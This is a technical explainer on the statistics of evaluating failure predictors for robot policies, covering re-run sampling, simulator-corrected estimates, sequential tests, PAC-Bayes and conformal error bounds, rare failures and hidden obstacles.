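|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 9% to 100% |
| 20 | 15 | 22 minutes | 9.7% to 14.9% |
| 40 | 30 | 45 minutes | 10.3% to 13.7% |
| 100 | 75 | 1.9 hours | 11.0% to 12.7% |
| 200 | 150 | 3.7 hours | 11.8% |

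The first 20 re-runs remove most of the uncertainty. Going from 40 re-runs to 200 causes 120 more failures and narrows the range by only about three percentage points. The extra re-runs aren't worth it for most purposes, because the ranges describe only these 1,000 rollouts. Another 1,000 could easily have 12 or 30 missed failures instead of 20, which alone would move the FNR to about 7% or 17%.

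The estimate also depends on how accurate the labels are. If random slips triggered the alarms, the 40 re-runs would understate the share of correct alarms, and re-running all 200 would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

Some researchers choose the most informative trials instead of random ones. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests ways to do this with at most 100 real trials, in which the camera viewpoint, table height and object position vary. An operator who chooses trials this way can't simply scale up the results and needs a statistical model of how these factors affect success, so a random sample is easier to defend for labelling alarms.

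### Correcting simulated labels with real ones

A simulator can continue all 200 stopped rollouts at little cost, but some of its labels will be wrong. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few real measurements, uses the real re-runs to measure and remove the simulator's average error. With failure counted as 1 and success as 0, the estimate is

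share of correct alarms = share of all alarms that fail in simulation + average of (real outcome − simulated outcome) over the re-run alarms

Suppose the simulator leaves out hidden obstacles, so only 120 of the 200 rollouts (60%) fail in simulation. Of the 40 that the operator also re-runs, 30 (75%) fail in reality and 24 (60%) fail in simulation. The simulator therefore underestimates the failure rate by 15 percentage points on these 40, and adding that difference to the 60% for all 200 gives a corrected estimate of 75%.

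Forty re-runs alone gave the same 75%, so the simulation is useful only if it narrows the range. Whether it does depends on how often the two labels for the same alarm disagree. The table compares three hypothetical simulators, each combined with the same 40 re-runs.

| Simulator | Disagreements in 40 pairs | Range for correct alarms | Range for the FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 63% to 87% | 10.3% to 13.7% |
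| accurate | 2, one in each direction | 69% to 81% | 11.0% to 12.7% |
| leaves out hidden obstacles | 6, all too optimistic | 65% to 85% | 10.5% to 13.3% |
| as good as tossing a coin | 20 | 57% to 93% | 9.7% to 14.9% |

The operator learns about as much from 40 re-runs with the accurate simulator as from 100 re-runs without it, and the robot fails 45 fewer times. The range is wider with the coin-tossing simulator than with no simulation.

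Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied the method to robots in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). Their system, SureSim, estimates a policy's average performance rather than the share of correct alarms, but the arithmetic is the same. They used a Franka Panda, the same model of arm as in the mug trials, with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Software built a digital copy of each object from a single photograph.

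For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate and tested with other objects, the scores in simulation and reality had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 objects tested in both and 700 more in simulation only, the width of the range of possible average scores shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach this width than testing without simulation would have. With the VLA π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim needed just over 20% fewer real trials. In a third test the correlation was about zero, and simulation gave no advantage.

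More simulation doesn't remove this limit. In the tests where it helped, most of the benefit came from the first few hundred simulated objects, after which uncertainty about the simulator's error dominated. Badithela and colleagues got simulated and real results to agree better by using the same random seed for both. Because a single simulated run predicts a single real run poorly, they also averaged 20 simulated runs with starting positions spread over a 2 by 2 centimetre square around the real one.

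For a stopped robot, the correction can also carry over errors from the real re-runs, because it adjusts the simulated labels to match them. If the re-runs start from the beginning and don't repeat a slip from the stopped run, the corrected estimate will contain the same error as the re-runs. A simulator that continues from the exact moment of the alarm could have been right, and the correction would then make its labels less accurate.

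### Ending the test early

Checking the result after every trial and stopping when it looks good makes false conclusions more likely. An operator will still want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, because each re-run may damage the robot.

Suppose only half of a predictor's alarms are correct, and the operator wants to know whether the share is higher than half. With an ordinary statistical test after 20 re-runs, the operator needs at least 15 failures to conclude that it is, and chance alone produces that many in 2% of cases. If the operator instead tests after every re-run and stops at the first positive result, the risk of a false conclusion within 20 re-runs rises to 10%, because each extra test is another chance for a lucky streak to produce a positive result.

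Sequential tests set a stricter threshold that allows for repeated looks. In one simple version, the operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake that the next re-run will fail. A failure multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a success multiplies it by 0.5. If no more than half of the alarms are correct, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore look after every re-run, stop once the stake reaches 20, and conclude that more than half of the alarms are correct, with at most a 5% risk of reaching that conclusion when it is false.

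This takes eight re-runs if every one fails, and about two dozen on average if 75% fail. Showing that a good predictor works therefore takes fewer crashes, although a larger share of its re-runs crash.

Robotics researchers use more efficient versions to compare policies. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), the evaluator fixes the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the evaluator either stops with a result or runs another pair. The procedure is designed to minimize the average number of trials at the chosen error rate. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to partial credit, such as when a robot grasps an object but drops it on the way. This can shorten the test further because a partial-credit score gives more information about each trial than a plain success or failure.

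Comparing several policies at once needs another correction, because each comparison adds a chance of error. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) divides the total allowed chance of error, usually 10%, among all pairs of policies. When one comparison is settled, its share passes to the remaining ones, which then need less evidence. On one set of real trials with four policies, this took about half as many trials as a method that keeps the shares fixed. Predictions from a simulator or a video model can guide the order of the trials, and bad predictions do not invalidate the result. In a towel-folding test, good predictions saved only 9 of 204 trials.

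These studies rank policies, but the same tests could show which of two failure predictors has the larger share of correct alarms. The tests give only a yes-or-no result, and the share of failures when a test stops tends to be too high, because a chance run of failures ends the test sooner. An operator who needs the FNR itself should either fix the number of re-runs beforehand or use a confidence interval designed for early stopping.

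## What do the published error bounds guarantee?

Published error bounds limit how often a predictor will be wrong in new environments from the same source as the trials already run. Some bounds limit only false alarms. Some hold only on average over many calibrations, so the predictor's error rate on a particular robot can exceed them.

### A limit on misclassification error

Farid and colleagues derive their limits from PAC-Bayes theory. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the theory limits a model's error on new data and the limit itself holds with high probability. Their bound is

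error in new environments ≤ error in training environments + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) ÷ (2N)]

Both errors are misclassification errors, averaged over environments and over the network weights that the researchers draw from their trained distribution. The other symbols are:

- N is the number of environments used for the final fit.
- δ is the accepted risk that the bound is false because those N environments happened to be unrepresentative.
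- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the final fit moved the distribution over weights away from the first fit.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If 100 laboratories each drew their own training environments and computed the bound with δ = 0.01, on average at most one would get a false bound.

The KL term penalizes fitting the training environments too closely. Each weight has a normal distribution, and shifting its mean by one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the KL. Shifting a million weights by a hundredth of a standard deviation each gives a KL of 50, and shifting them by a tenth gives 5,000. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root then adds 5.5 percentage points in the first case and 50 in the second, which would make the bound useless.

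The first fit, on separate environments, keeps this penalty small because the final fit then has to move the distribution only a little. The theorem allows any starting distribution that the researchers choose without using the N environments in the bound.

The theorem also requires independent data points, but two camera images taken 0.05 seconds apart are not independent because they show nearly the same scene. Farid and colleagues therefore give each rollout a single error value of 0 or 1. These values are independent because the environments are drawn independently and the policy is deterministic. The proof then uses an environment in place of a single input, and the error of the whole rollout in place of the error of a single prediction.

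A longer rollout therefore adds no evidence: a ten-second flight gives 200 images but counts as one data point. A hundred flights through the same obstacle field, with one obstacle moved each time, would not count as a hundred data points either, because the environments would not be independent.

The number of environments sets a minimum for the square-root term, even if the final fit leaves the weights unchanged and the KL is zero. Farid and colleagues don't report their δ, so the table uses δ = 0.01 as an illustration.

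| Environments (N) | Added to the training error, at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.6 points |
| 5,000 | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 2.2 points |

With 100 environments, even a predictor that made no errors in training would have an error bound of 19.5%, which is worse than the 12.4% error of never raising an alarm with the arm's High policy. With 10,000 environments the added term is small, but if each real flight took a minute, collecting the data would take a week of nonstop flying, and about 2,500 flights would crash in the standard setting. The training labels therefore came from simulation.

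### Bounds and simulated errors

In all five settings, the error in new simulated environments was 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points below the bound. The last two columns, calculated from the bound and the policy's failure rate, show the highest FNR if every error were a missed failure and the highest FPR if every error were a false alarm.

| Robot and setting | Policy failure rate | Bound | Simulated error | Highest possible FNR | Highest possible FPR |
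|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, standard | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 51% | 17% |
| Drone, occluded | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 30% | 32% |
| Arm, High policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 70% | 10% |
| Arm, Medium policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 58% | 17% |
| Arm, Low policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 29% | 28% |

Each of the five predictors is provably better than always raising an alarm or never raising one, because its error bound is well below the error of either strategy. But if a policy rarely fails, a low misclassification error proves little about the share of failures the predictor misses. The High policy has the lowest bound, 8.7%, yet its predictor could still miss 70% of failures without exceeding that bound.

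For the arm, the gaps between the bound and the simulated error are smaller than the 3.1 points that the formula adds at N = 5,000 with δ = 0.01. This is possible because the formula adds those points to the training error, which is usually a little lower than the error in new environments. A larger δ would also make the added term smaller.

Testing a finished predictor in new environments can give an even tighter bound. If the predictor is wrong in 10.1% of 10,000 new environments, the upper bound on its error at 99% confidence is about 10.8%, compared with the drone's PAC-Bayes bound of 12.8%. The PAC-Bayes approach has the advantage of using the same rollouts for the final fit and the guarantee, and training can minimise the bound directly.

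The bound also applies only to the average error rate over all the weights that the trained distribution can produce, and in the experiments the researchers drew new weights for each test environment. An operator who draws one set of weights and keeps it has a weaker guarantee. In the drone's standard setting, up to half of the possible draws could have an error rate of 25.6% or more without violating the bound of 12.8%. Testing the chosen weights in new environments would provide the missing guarantee for those weights.

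### Why the predictor with the lowest error may never raise an alarm

Farid and colleagues' one-step example shows how misclassification error becomes misleading as failures get rarer. In its general form, the policy fails if the visible number o and the hidden number ε add up to at least c. For a given o, the policy fails if ε is at least c − o, which has a probability of

(1 − c + o) ÷ 2

as long as this value is between 0 and 1. The predictor with the lowest misclassification error raises an alarm when this probability exceeds one half, which happens when o is greater than c. If c = 1, the case described earlier, o can never be greater than c, so no alarm ever comes.

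The next table uses the paper's formulas for this predictor at several values of c.

| c | Policy failure rate | FNR | FPR | Misclassification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 28.1% | 44.4% | 13.0% | 21.9% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 69.4% | 5.5% | 17% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |

The misclassification error halves from the top row to the bottom, while the predictor becomes useless. Missed failures make up 12.5% of all rollouts in every row, so they become a larger share of the failures as the policy fails less often, until the predictor misses every failure at c = 1.

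Minimising the FNR and the FPR instead avoids this problem. If the two matter equally, the best predictor for c = 1 raises an alarm whenever the probability of failure exceeds its average of 12.5%, which happens when o > 0.25. It catches about 94% of failures but raises false alarms in 29% of successes. Its misclassification error is 26.6%, more than twice that of the silent predictor, but it would be much more useful on a robot that can crash.

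A predictor can raise correct alarms even when failures are rare. The arm's High policy also fails in about 12% of simulated rollouts, but its predictor has an error of 5.8%, which it could not reach without raising correct alarms. It can do this because the wrist camera usually shows enough to identify a coming failure as more likely than not, whereas o never does.

### Separate limits for missed failures and false alarms

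Farid and colleagues therefore derive a second bound, which they call class-conditional. It limits the weighted error

(1 − λ) · FNR + λ · FPR

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With λ = 0 the bound limits the FNR alone, and with λ = 1 it limits the FPR alone.

The original proof doesn't apply directly because the theorem needs an error measure that doesn't depend on the training set, whereas the denominator of the FNR, the number of failures, depends on which environments are in that set. The adapted proof replaces the observed shares of successes and failures with lower bounds, p₀ and p₁, that hold with high probability. It then rescales the error to keep it between 0 and 1.

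The price is a larger addition to the training error:

margin = (5/3) · √[(1 − p) · ln(2/δ) ÷ (N · p)] + C · √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) ÷ (2N)]

Here p is the smaller of p₀ and p₁, and C = λ/p₀ + (1 − λ)/p₁. The first part allows for uncertainty about how common the rarer outcome is. The second part is C times the square root from the simpler bound. For the FNR, C is 1/p₁, so if the policy fails in a quarter of rollouts, the square root is multiplied by four.

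| Policy failure rate | Margin for the FNR, at least |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3 points |
| 25% | 15.5 points |
| 10% | 33.8 points |

These values again assume N = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and a KL of zero.

The researchers trained the drone's predictor with different penalties for missed failures and compared the bounds with the error rates in 20,000 new simulated environments. They did the same for the arm with the Medium policy. In both cases, the measured rates followed the bounds closely. A designer can therefore choose a trade-off, such as fewer missed crashes in exchange for more unnecessary landings, and get a limit for each error rate. In the earlier table, the standard drone's FNR limit of 51% comes from the limit on misclassification error. The class-conditional bound can replace it with a direct limit on FNR.

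### Calibrating the threshold on successful rollouts

Conformal prediction needs far fewer rollouts because it takes an already trained predictor and chooses only the threshold above which the predictor's failure score triggers an alarm.

In the simplest version, the operator records the highest score in each of n successful rollouts. For a false alarm target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these n values, where k is (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up. With 50 rollouts and α = 10%, k is 46. When the highest score of a new successful rollout is ranked together with the 50 recorded values, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top 5, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 51, or 9.8%.

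The argument works for any score and any robot if the new rollout is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the 51 rollouts is equally likely. This condition is slightly weaker than the independence that PAC-Bayes bounds require. Exchangeability fails if the surroundings change after calibration.

Lower targets need more successful rollouts. If k exceeds n, no recorded value is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the predictor can never raise an alarm. A target of 10% needs at least 9 successful rollouts, 5% needs 19, and 1% needs 99. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests on a real arm, 12 to 14 successes were too few for any target below about 7%.

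*SAFE* and FIPER, the predictor by Römer and colleagues, use a version with a threshold that changes over time. Scores often rise during a rollout, so a constant threshold high enough for the end can be too high for the beginning. For FIPER, Römer and colleagues split the successful rollouts into two groups. They use the first to compute the average score at each step, and the second to measure how far a successful rollout strays above or below that average, which sets the width of a band around it. The alarm goes off when the score rises above the band.

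Römer and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that FIPER raises a false alarm in a new successful rollout with probability at most δ, if the rollout comes from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts. Here δ is the false alarm target, not the risk that the bound is false. The bound holds because FIPER raises an alarm only if both its novelty score and its entropy score exceed their thresholds. It therefore can't raise false alarms more often than either score would alone, so if each score has a false alarm rate of at most δ, FIPER does too.

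If either score can trigger an alarm, as the paper recommends for dangerous tasks, the false alarms can add up, so the same reasoning guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 2δ.

The proposition limits only false alarms. Römer and colleagues point out that limiting missed failures would require failure data, which their method deliberately avoids. Even an uninformative score would satisfy the proposition. If a predictor used a random number drawn at the start of each rollout as its score, a 10% target would give about 10% false alarms, but the predictor would catch only about 10% of failures.

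Their experiments don't fully meet the proposition's conditions:

- They trained the novelty score on the same successful rollouts that set its threshold. The score is then too low on those rollouts, which makes the threshold too low for new ones. The entropy score has no network to train, although it takes its cell sizes from those rollouts, and the proof needs only one properly calibrated score.
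- They averaged their results over targets from 1% to 10%. By the rule for constant thresholds, the ten rollouts from each real task support only the 10% target.

In the tests, the band gave false alarms in 16% of successful rollouts and the constant threshold in 13%. The proposition covers both methods. Both rates are above every target, but they don't contradict the proposition because most of the test rollouts took place in deliberately altered surroundings. The band caught 72% of failures, and no bound applies to that rate.

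### On average, or for this robot?

Farid and colleagues object that conformal prediction limits the error only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. An operator has just one calibration set. If its rollouts have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low, and the robot will raise too many false alarms for as long as the operator uses that threshold.

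In the paper's one-step example, the error target was 5%. The average error over many calibrated predictors met this target, but the errors of individual predictors varied widely and many exceeded it.

With a constant threshold, simple counting gives the probability of exceeding the target false alarm rate. For a 10% target and 50 successful rollouts, 43% of calibration sets lead to a false alarm rate above 10%, and 11% lead to one above 15%. With 1,000 rollouts, just under half still exceed 10%, but only about 2% exceed 12%. More data makes large overshoots rare, but the target still applies only to the average across calibration sets.

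A PAC-Bayes bound limits the error, and a separate parameter, δ, limits the chance that the bound is false. At N = 10,000, reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the added term only from 2.2 to 2.7 points. Farid and colleagues consider it much harder to reduce the share of bad predictors in conformal prediction. They call a version of conformal prediction with high-probability guarantees computationally intractable in all but very simple cases.

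The objection applies to the bounds published for *SAFE* and FIPER, but for a single threshold on a finished score, an operator can meet it by using the second-highest of the 50 calibration values instead of the fifth-highest. The false alarm rate then exceeds 10% for only 3.4% of calibration sets. The average false alarm rate drops to 3.9%, but the higher threshold will also miss more failures.

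Podolinsky and colleagues' experiments show the same effect on robot data. They calibrated their predictor, VLA-TuG, with simple conformal thresholds in 14 runs on the LIBERO-X benchmark. The runs differed in the held-out tasks or in how the data was divided. On new rollouts of familiar tasks, the average false alarm rate was 9.3% for a target of 10%, 14.2% for 15% and 19.2% for 20%. The average met every target, but at each target only 57% of the individual runs did.

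### Limiting missed failures and false alarms together

Podolinsky and colleagues use a different method, Learn-then-Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed for calibrating predictive models. The operator sets two targets in advance, a false positive rate of at most α and an early true positive rate (the share of failures caught in time) of at least β. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, every threshold the method accepts meets both targets. The researchers use δ = 0.1.

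Limiting missed failures requires failed rollouts with known failure times. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. The method works as follows:

1. It takes a grid of 181 possible thresholds.
2. For each threshold, it starts from the assumption that the threshold violates at least one target, and calculates how likely results as good as those in the calibration set would then be.
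3. It accepts the threshold only if this probability is very low for both targets.
4. Among the accepted thresholds, it chooses the one that catches the most failures in time. If it has accepted none, it abstains.

Testing many thresholds increases the risk of accepting a bad one by chance. The method therefore starts a search at each of 40 points on the grid and moves upwards until a threshold fails the test. It divides the total risk of 10% equally among the 40 searches, so each has a risk limit of 0.25%.

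The test is strict. Suppose the calibration set has 80 successes and 110 failures, and both targets are 15%. A threshold passes only if it raises an alarm in at most 3 of the 80 successes (3.8%) and catches at least 29 of the 110 failures in time (26%). If the false alarm target is 10%, it may raise an alarm in at most one of the 80 successes.

The table shows results on new rollouts of familiar tasks. For each false alarm target, Podolinsky and colleagues searched for the highest early detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the 14 runs.

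| False alarm target | Early detection target | Runs certified | Average false alarm rate | Average early detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| at most 15% | at least 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% | 39.2% |
| at most 20% | at least 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% |
| at most 30% | at least 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| at most 50% | at least 65% | 10 of 14 | 31.1% | 84.5% |

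Both targets held in every certified run. For false alarm targets from 15% to 50%, the method abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, and at 10% it abstained in all of them. An abstention is useful because the operator learns before deployment that the predictor or the amount of calibration data can't support the requested error rates. The simple conformal method, by contrast, returns a threshold in every run.

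The certified targets are modest. If the predictor is guaranteed to catch at least 35% of failures in time, it could still miss the other 65% or catch them too late. The predictor did much better than its guarantees, partly because the calibration sets are small and the method has to allow for the chance that they are unrepresentative.

The comparison with conformal calibration is also hard to interpret, because the two success rates cover different sets of runs. The 100% for Learn-then-Test counts only certified runs, while the 57% for simple conformal thresholds counts all 14, including those in which Learn-then-Test abstained, which may have been harder. Learn-then-Test's extra caution also means that it catches fewer failures in time. At a false alarm target of 15%, it caught 39.2% on average, compared with 64.8% for the conformal thresholds.

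This caution is worthwhile if the operator has to vouch for one particular robot. A company that runs hundreds of separately calibrated robots and cares about their total number of false alarms could accept the average guarantee and catch more failures. Both guarantees cover only rollouts that resemble the calibration set.

### How likely is an alarm to be right?

*SAFE* describes an alarm from its calibrated threshold as declaring a failure with a "nominal confidence" of 1 − α. With α = 10%, the 90% is the share of successful rollouts without an alarm, not the share of alarms that are right.

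Bayes' rule gives the actual probability from the policy's failure rate q and the two error rates:

P(failure | alarm) = q · (1 − FNR) ÷ [q · (1 − FNR) + (1 − q) · FPR]

The numerator is the share of all rollouts with a correct alarm, and the denominator is the share with any alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues turn this into a guarantee by inserting the worst values that their two targets allow:

P(failure | alarm) ≥ q · β ÷ [q · β + (1 − q) · α]

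A bound on false alarms alone can't give such a result, because β could be zero.

In the LIBERO-X runs, about 58% of the calibration rollouts were failures. When the targets for false alarms and early detection are both 15%, α and β cancel out and the guaranteed share of correct alarms is 58%, no better than for alarms raised at random. With targets of 20% for false alarms and 35% for early detection, the guaranteed share rises to 70.7%. The actual shares on familiar tasks were much higher, at 92.5% and 89.7%.

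These high numbers depend on a policy that fails more often than it succeeds. The next table uses the second pair of targets and varies only the failure rate.

| Policy failure rate | Guaranteed share of correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 58% | 71% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 1% | 2% |

To guarantee that at least half of the alarms are correct for a policy that fails once in a hundred rollouts, β must be at least 99 times α. A predictor that catches 35% of failures would need a false positive rate below about 0.35%.

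The operator also has to know q. Podolinsky and colleagues estimate it from the calibration set and suggest updating it with a moving average during operation. A cautious low estimate is enough, because the guarantee only gets stronger as q rises. But once alarms stop the robot, the operator can no longer observe q directly and needs the true labels of some stopped rollouts.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that a correct alarm comes in time. It counts any alarm in a failed rollout as correct, even one that comes after the failure.

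### Policies that rarely fail

Farid and colleagues say that rare failures limit their approach and statistical methods in general. For a policy that succeeds in 99.9% of rollouts, they expect that a meaningful guarantee may require a very large number of training samples.

Even the simplest test requires 59 failures without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the false negative rate (FNR) is below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%. The number of rollouts needed to collect 59 failures depends on how often the policy fails.

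| Policy | Failure rate | Rollouts for about 59 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, occluded | 51.4% | 115 |
| Arm, High policy | 12.4% | 476 |
| Hypothetical | 1% | 5,900 |
| Hypothetical | 0.1% | 59,000 |

At the RoboDojo benchmark's 67 seconds per trial, 59,000 real trials would take 46 days without a break. Even a good predictor, with a true FNR of 1%, has only a 55% chance of passing the test by catching all 59 failures. If it misses one, the operator needs 93 failures in total to prove the same limit, which takes about 93,000 rollouts.

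The PAC-Bayes bounds need far more environments to be useful when failures are rare. If a policy fails once in 1,000 rollouts, a predictor that never raises an alarm has a misclassification error of 0.1%. With δ = 0.01, the term the bound adds to the training error falls below 0.1% only after about 6.6 million environments. With fewer, the bound can't show that a predictor has a lower error than one that never raises an alarm.

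The class-conditional bound doesn't solve this. Farid and colleagues remark that a fixed number of examples of the rarer outcome is enough to obtain a bound, whatever the failure rate. This is true of the first part of the margin, but the second part keeps growing as failures become rarer. With 2,500 failures, the margin for the FNR is at least 15.5 percentage points if they come from 10,000 rollouts and at least 56 points if they come from 250,000. For a policy that fails once in 1,000 rollouts, getting the second part alone below 5 points takes more than three billion rollouts. At that failure rate, testing the finished predictor directly requires far fewer rollouts to establish a guarantee.

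A very reliable policy makes it easy to limit false alarms, since almost every rollout is a success that can be used for calibration. The 99 successes needed for a 1% target would take about 100 rollouts. Limiting missed failures takes hundreds of times as many rollouts, because it requires 59 failures and the policy rarely fails. Researchers can collect failures faster by making the task harder, but those failures then measure how well the predictor works on the harder task, where the policy may fail for different reasons.

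## What is left of the guarantee in novel or occluded surroundings?

The published bounds cover only one of two kinds of "novel" surroundings. The first is a new draw from the same source, such as an obstacle field that a drone has never flown through but that comes from the same random procedure as its training fields. The second is a new source, such as a furnished warehouse for a drone trained only among scattered pillars. Farid and colleagues use "novel" in the first sense. Their bounds hold for new draws, and they name environments from a new source as future work.

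Simple arithmetic shows how much a bound loses when the source changes. Suppose a share s of the new environments comes from another source, where the predictor's error is unknown. All that remains certain is that

error ≤ (1 − s) · bound + s

The drone's bound is 12.8% in the standard setting. It rises to 21.5% if a tenth of the environments come from elsewhere, to 42% if a third do, and to 100% if all do. The predictor may still work well in those other environments, but the bound is not evidence that it will.

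Farid and colleagues suggest distributionally robust bounds as a possible extension. Such a bound holds for every source within a chosen distance of the training source, but the limit is higher. The designer has to choose the distance in advance, and the training data contain no information about how different the next building will be.

A predictor can also be trained in surroundings that are new to the policy. Farid and colleagues chose settings that are hard for the drone's policies and trained the predictors on rollouts from those settings. The guarantee therefore applies in surroundings the policy was never trained for, provided that someone first collects thousands of rollouts there.

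### Hidden obstacles limit every predictor

Occlusion can occur without any change of source, and it doesn't make a bound false. It limits how good any predictor can be.

Two drone flights can be identical except that in one, an obstacle on the drone's path is hidden behind a wall. The obstacle comes into view only when it is too late for the drone to brake. Until then, both flights produce the same images, so the predictor raises an alarm in both or in neither.

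The same applies to error rates over many flights. Suppose nothing visible before the braking deadline depends on whether the hidden obstacle is there, and the drone crashes only if it is. A predictor that raises an alarm in 30% of the flights with the obstacle must then also raise one in 30% of the flights without it. It catches 30% of the crashes and stops 30% of the safe flights. For alarms that come in time, this means

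FNR + FPR = 100%

Changing the threshold only reduces one type of error by increasing the other. A larger network or more training flights would not help, because the images do not contain the missing information.

Often the images contain part of it. Suppose the edge of the obstacle shows in time in 70% of the flights that would crash, and no edge ever shows in a safe flight. A predictor can catch those 70% without a single false alarm. To catch 90%, it must also raise alarms in two thirds of the flights without a visible edge, which include all the safe ones, so its FPR jumps from zero to 67%. The general limit is

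1 − FNR − FPR ≤ D

where D is the total variation distance between the sensor readings of failing and successful rollouts. D is 0 if the readings have the same distribution in both groups, and 1 if no reading could come from both. In the example, D is 0.7.

A PAC-Bayes bound remains valid in all these cases because it is computed from the predictor's errors in the training environments. Hidden obstacles increase those errors, which raises the bound. A designer can therefore see the effect of hidden obstacles before deployment, but gets no such warning if the deployment environments come from a different source.

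Benchmarks tend to leave out the hardest cases. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) adds occlusion to the LIBERO simulation tasks by generating scenes in which something blocks the view of objects that matter for the task. It rejects scenes in which the target is almost completely invisible, because the task would then be infeasible. This is sensible for testing policies, but it means that some of the target usually remains in view. Podolinsky and colleagues used these tasks for their occluded episodes. The occlusion affects the outside camera, and the wrist camera may show what that camera misses. Good results on such tasks are therefore evidence about partly hidden objects, but provide little evidence about hazards that no camera shows in time.

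### Why the drone's predictor still worked

In the occluded drone setting, the predictor had a misclassification error of 12.5% in simulation, compared with 48.6% for always raising an alarm. The images must therefore have contained useful information about the hidden obstacles. The experimental setup suggests two possible sources of that information, although Farid and colleagues did not test either.

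One clue is the placement of the obstacles. The extra obstacles stand only in spots hidden by the first ones, so a visible obstacle may have another behind it, and a path that curves behind it is riskier than one through open space. The predictor can learn this rule without an image of the hidden obstacle. It can also learn which path the drone is likely to take, because the policy chooses the path from the image taken at the starting point, which the predictor also receives.

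The other source is the new images that the predictor, unlike the policy, receives during the flight. Some hidden obstacles may come into view too late for the drone to brake, and the 12.5% doesn't show how many, because any alarm before the crash counts as correct. The real flights are better evidence on this point, since the drone stopped safely after its correct alarms, but there were only nine of them.

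New images remain useful wherever the drone flies, including in a new building, but the placement rule holds only where people or machines put obstacles behind other obstacles. The table shows a hypothetical predictor that uses only this rule and raises an alarm whenever the path leads behind a visible obstacle. The drone takes such a path in 60 of 100 flights in each place.

| Per 100 flights | Obstacles usually hidden behind others | Space behind obstacles mostly empty |
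|---|---|---|
| Crashes on the 60 paths behind an obstacle | 48 | 6 |
| Crashes on the other 40 paths | 4 | 4 |
| FPR | 25% | 60% |
| FNR | 8% | 40% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80% | 10% |

In the second environment, the FNR and FPR add up to 100%, so random alarms would do just as well. But the images from the starting point could be identical in both environments, and a novelty detector would then have nothing to detect. New images during the flight would show that the space is empty, but an early alarm stops the drone before it receives them.

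A simulation could show how much the real predictor relies on placement. An engineer would remove only the hidden obstacles from the test environments and run the predictor again. If it still raised nearly as many alarms, it would be reacting mainly to the visible obstacles.

Each of the two drone settings had its own policy and its own predictor, so the good result in the occluded setting is no evidence that the predictor from the standard setting can handle hidden obstacles. The standard setting had random obstacles and mostly straight paths, so training there was much less likely to teach the predictor that the space behind an obstacle is dangerous. Farid and colleagues did not report testing either predictor in the other setting.

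### Safety filters and space that nobody can see

A safety filter, which checks each action against a map, also needs information about hidden obstacles. Farid and colleagues note that the map can be given in advance or estimated while the robot moves. A map given in advance can include obstacles the camera cannot see, and the filter will then avoid them. A map built from the robot's camera has a gap behind every visible object, and the engineer must decide how the filter treats those gaps.

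If the filter treats unseen space as free, it lets the drone fly into a hidden obstacle, and its proof of safety holds only for the obstacles on the map. If it treats unseen space as occupied, it prevents the crash but may block most of the curved paths in the occluded setting, including the safe ones. A failure predictor has the same trade-off between missed failures and false alarms, but the balance depends on what the predictor learned in training rather than on a fixed assumption about unseen space.

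A robot can escape this trade-off by moving more slowly. If the drone brakes evenly and needs half a second to stop from speed v, it covers a distance of 0.25 · v while braking. Collecting four images takes another 0.15 seconds, in which it covers 0.15 · v. To stop for an obstacle that comes into view at a distance d, it needs

0.4 · v ≤ d

The drone may fly at up to 2.5 metres per second if obstacles can appear one metre ahead, and at up to 1.25 if they can appear half a metre ahead. These limits are cautious because a slower drone also needs less time to brake, but they don't account for computing delays or moving obstacles. Slower flight helps both filters and predictors because more obstacles come into view while the drone still has time to brake.

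Researchers have also trained networks to act as filters using camera images instead of a map. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) learn a safety value function, which scores how safe the robot's situation is, and use it to detect failures. According to Farid and colleagues, the method gives no explicit guarantee on failure prediction. The limit on FNR and FPR still applies, as it does to any alarm that a network computes from the robot's cameras.

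### The same predictor where failures are rarer

A change of surroundings can make alarms less trustworthy even if the predictor's FPR and FNR stay the same. The table shows 2,000 rollouts with a predictor that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 15% of rollouts that would have succeeded.

| Policy failure rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Share of alarms that are correct |
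|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 918 | 147 | 102 | 86% |
| 25% | 450 | 225 | 50 | 67% |
| 5% | 90 | 285 | 10 | 24% |

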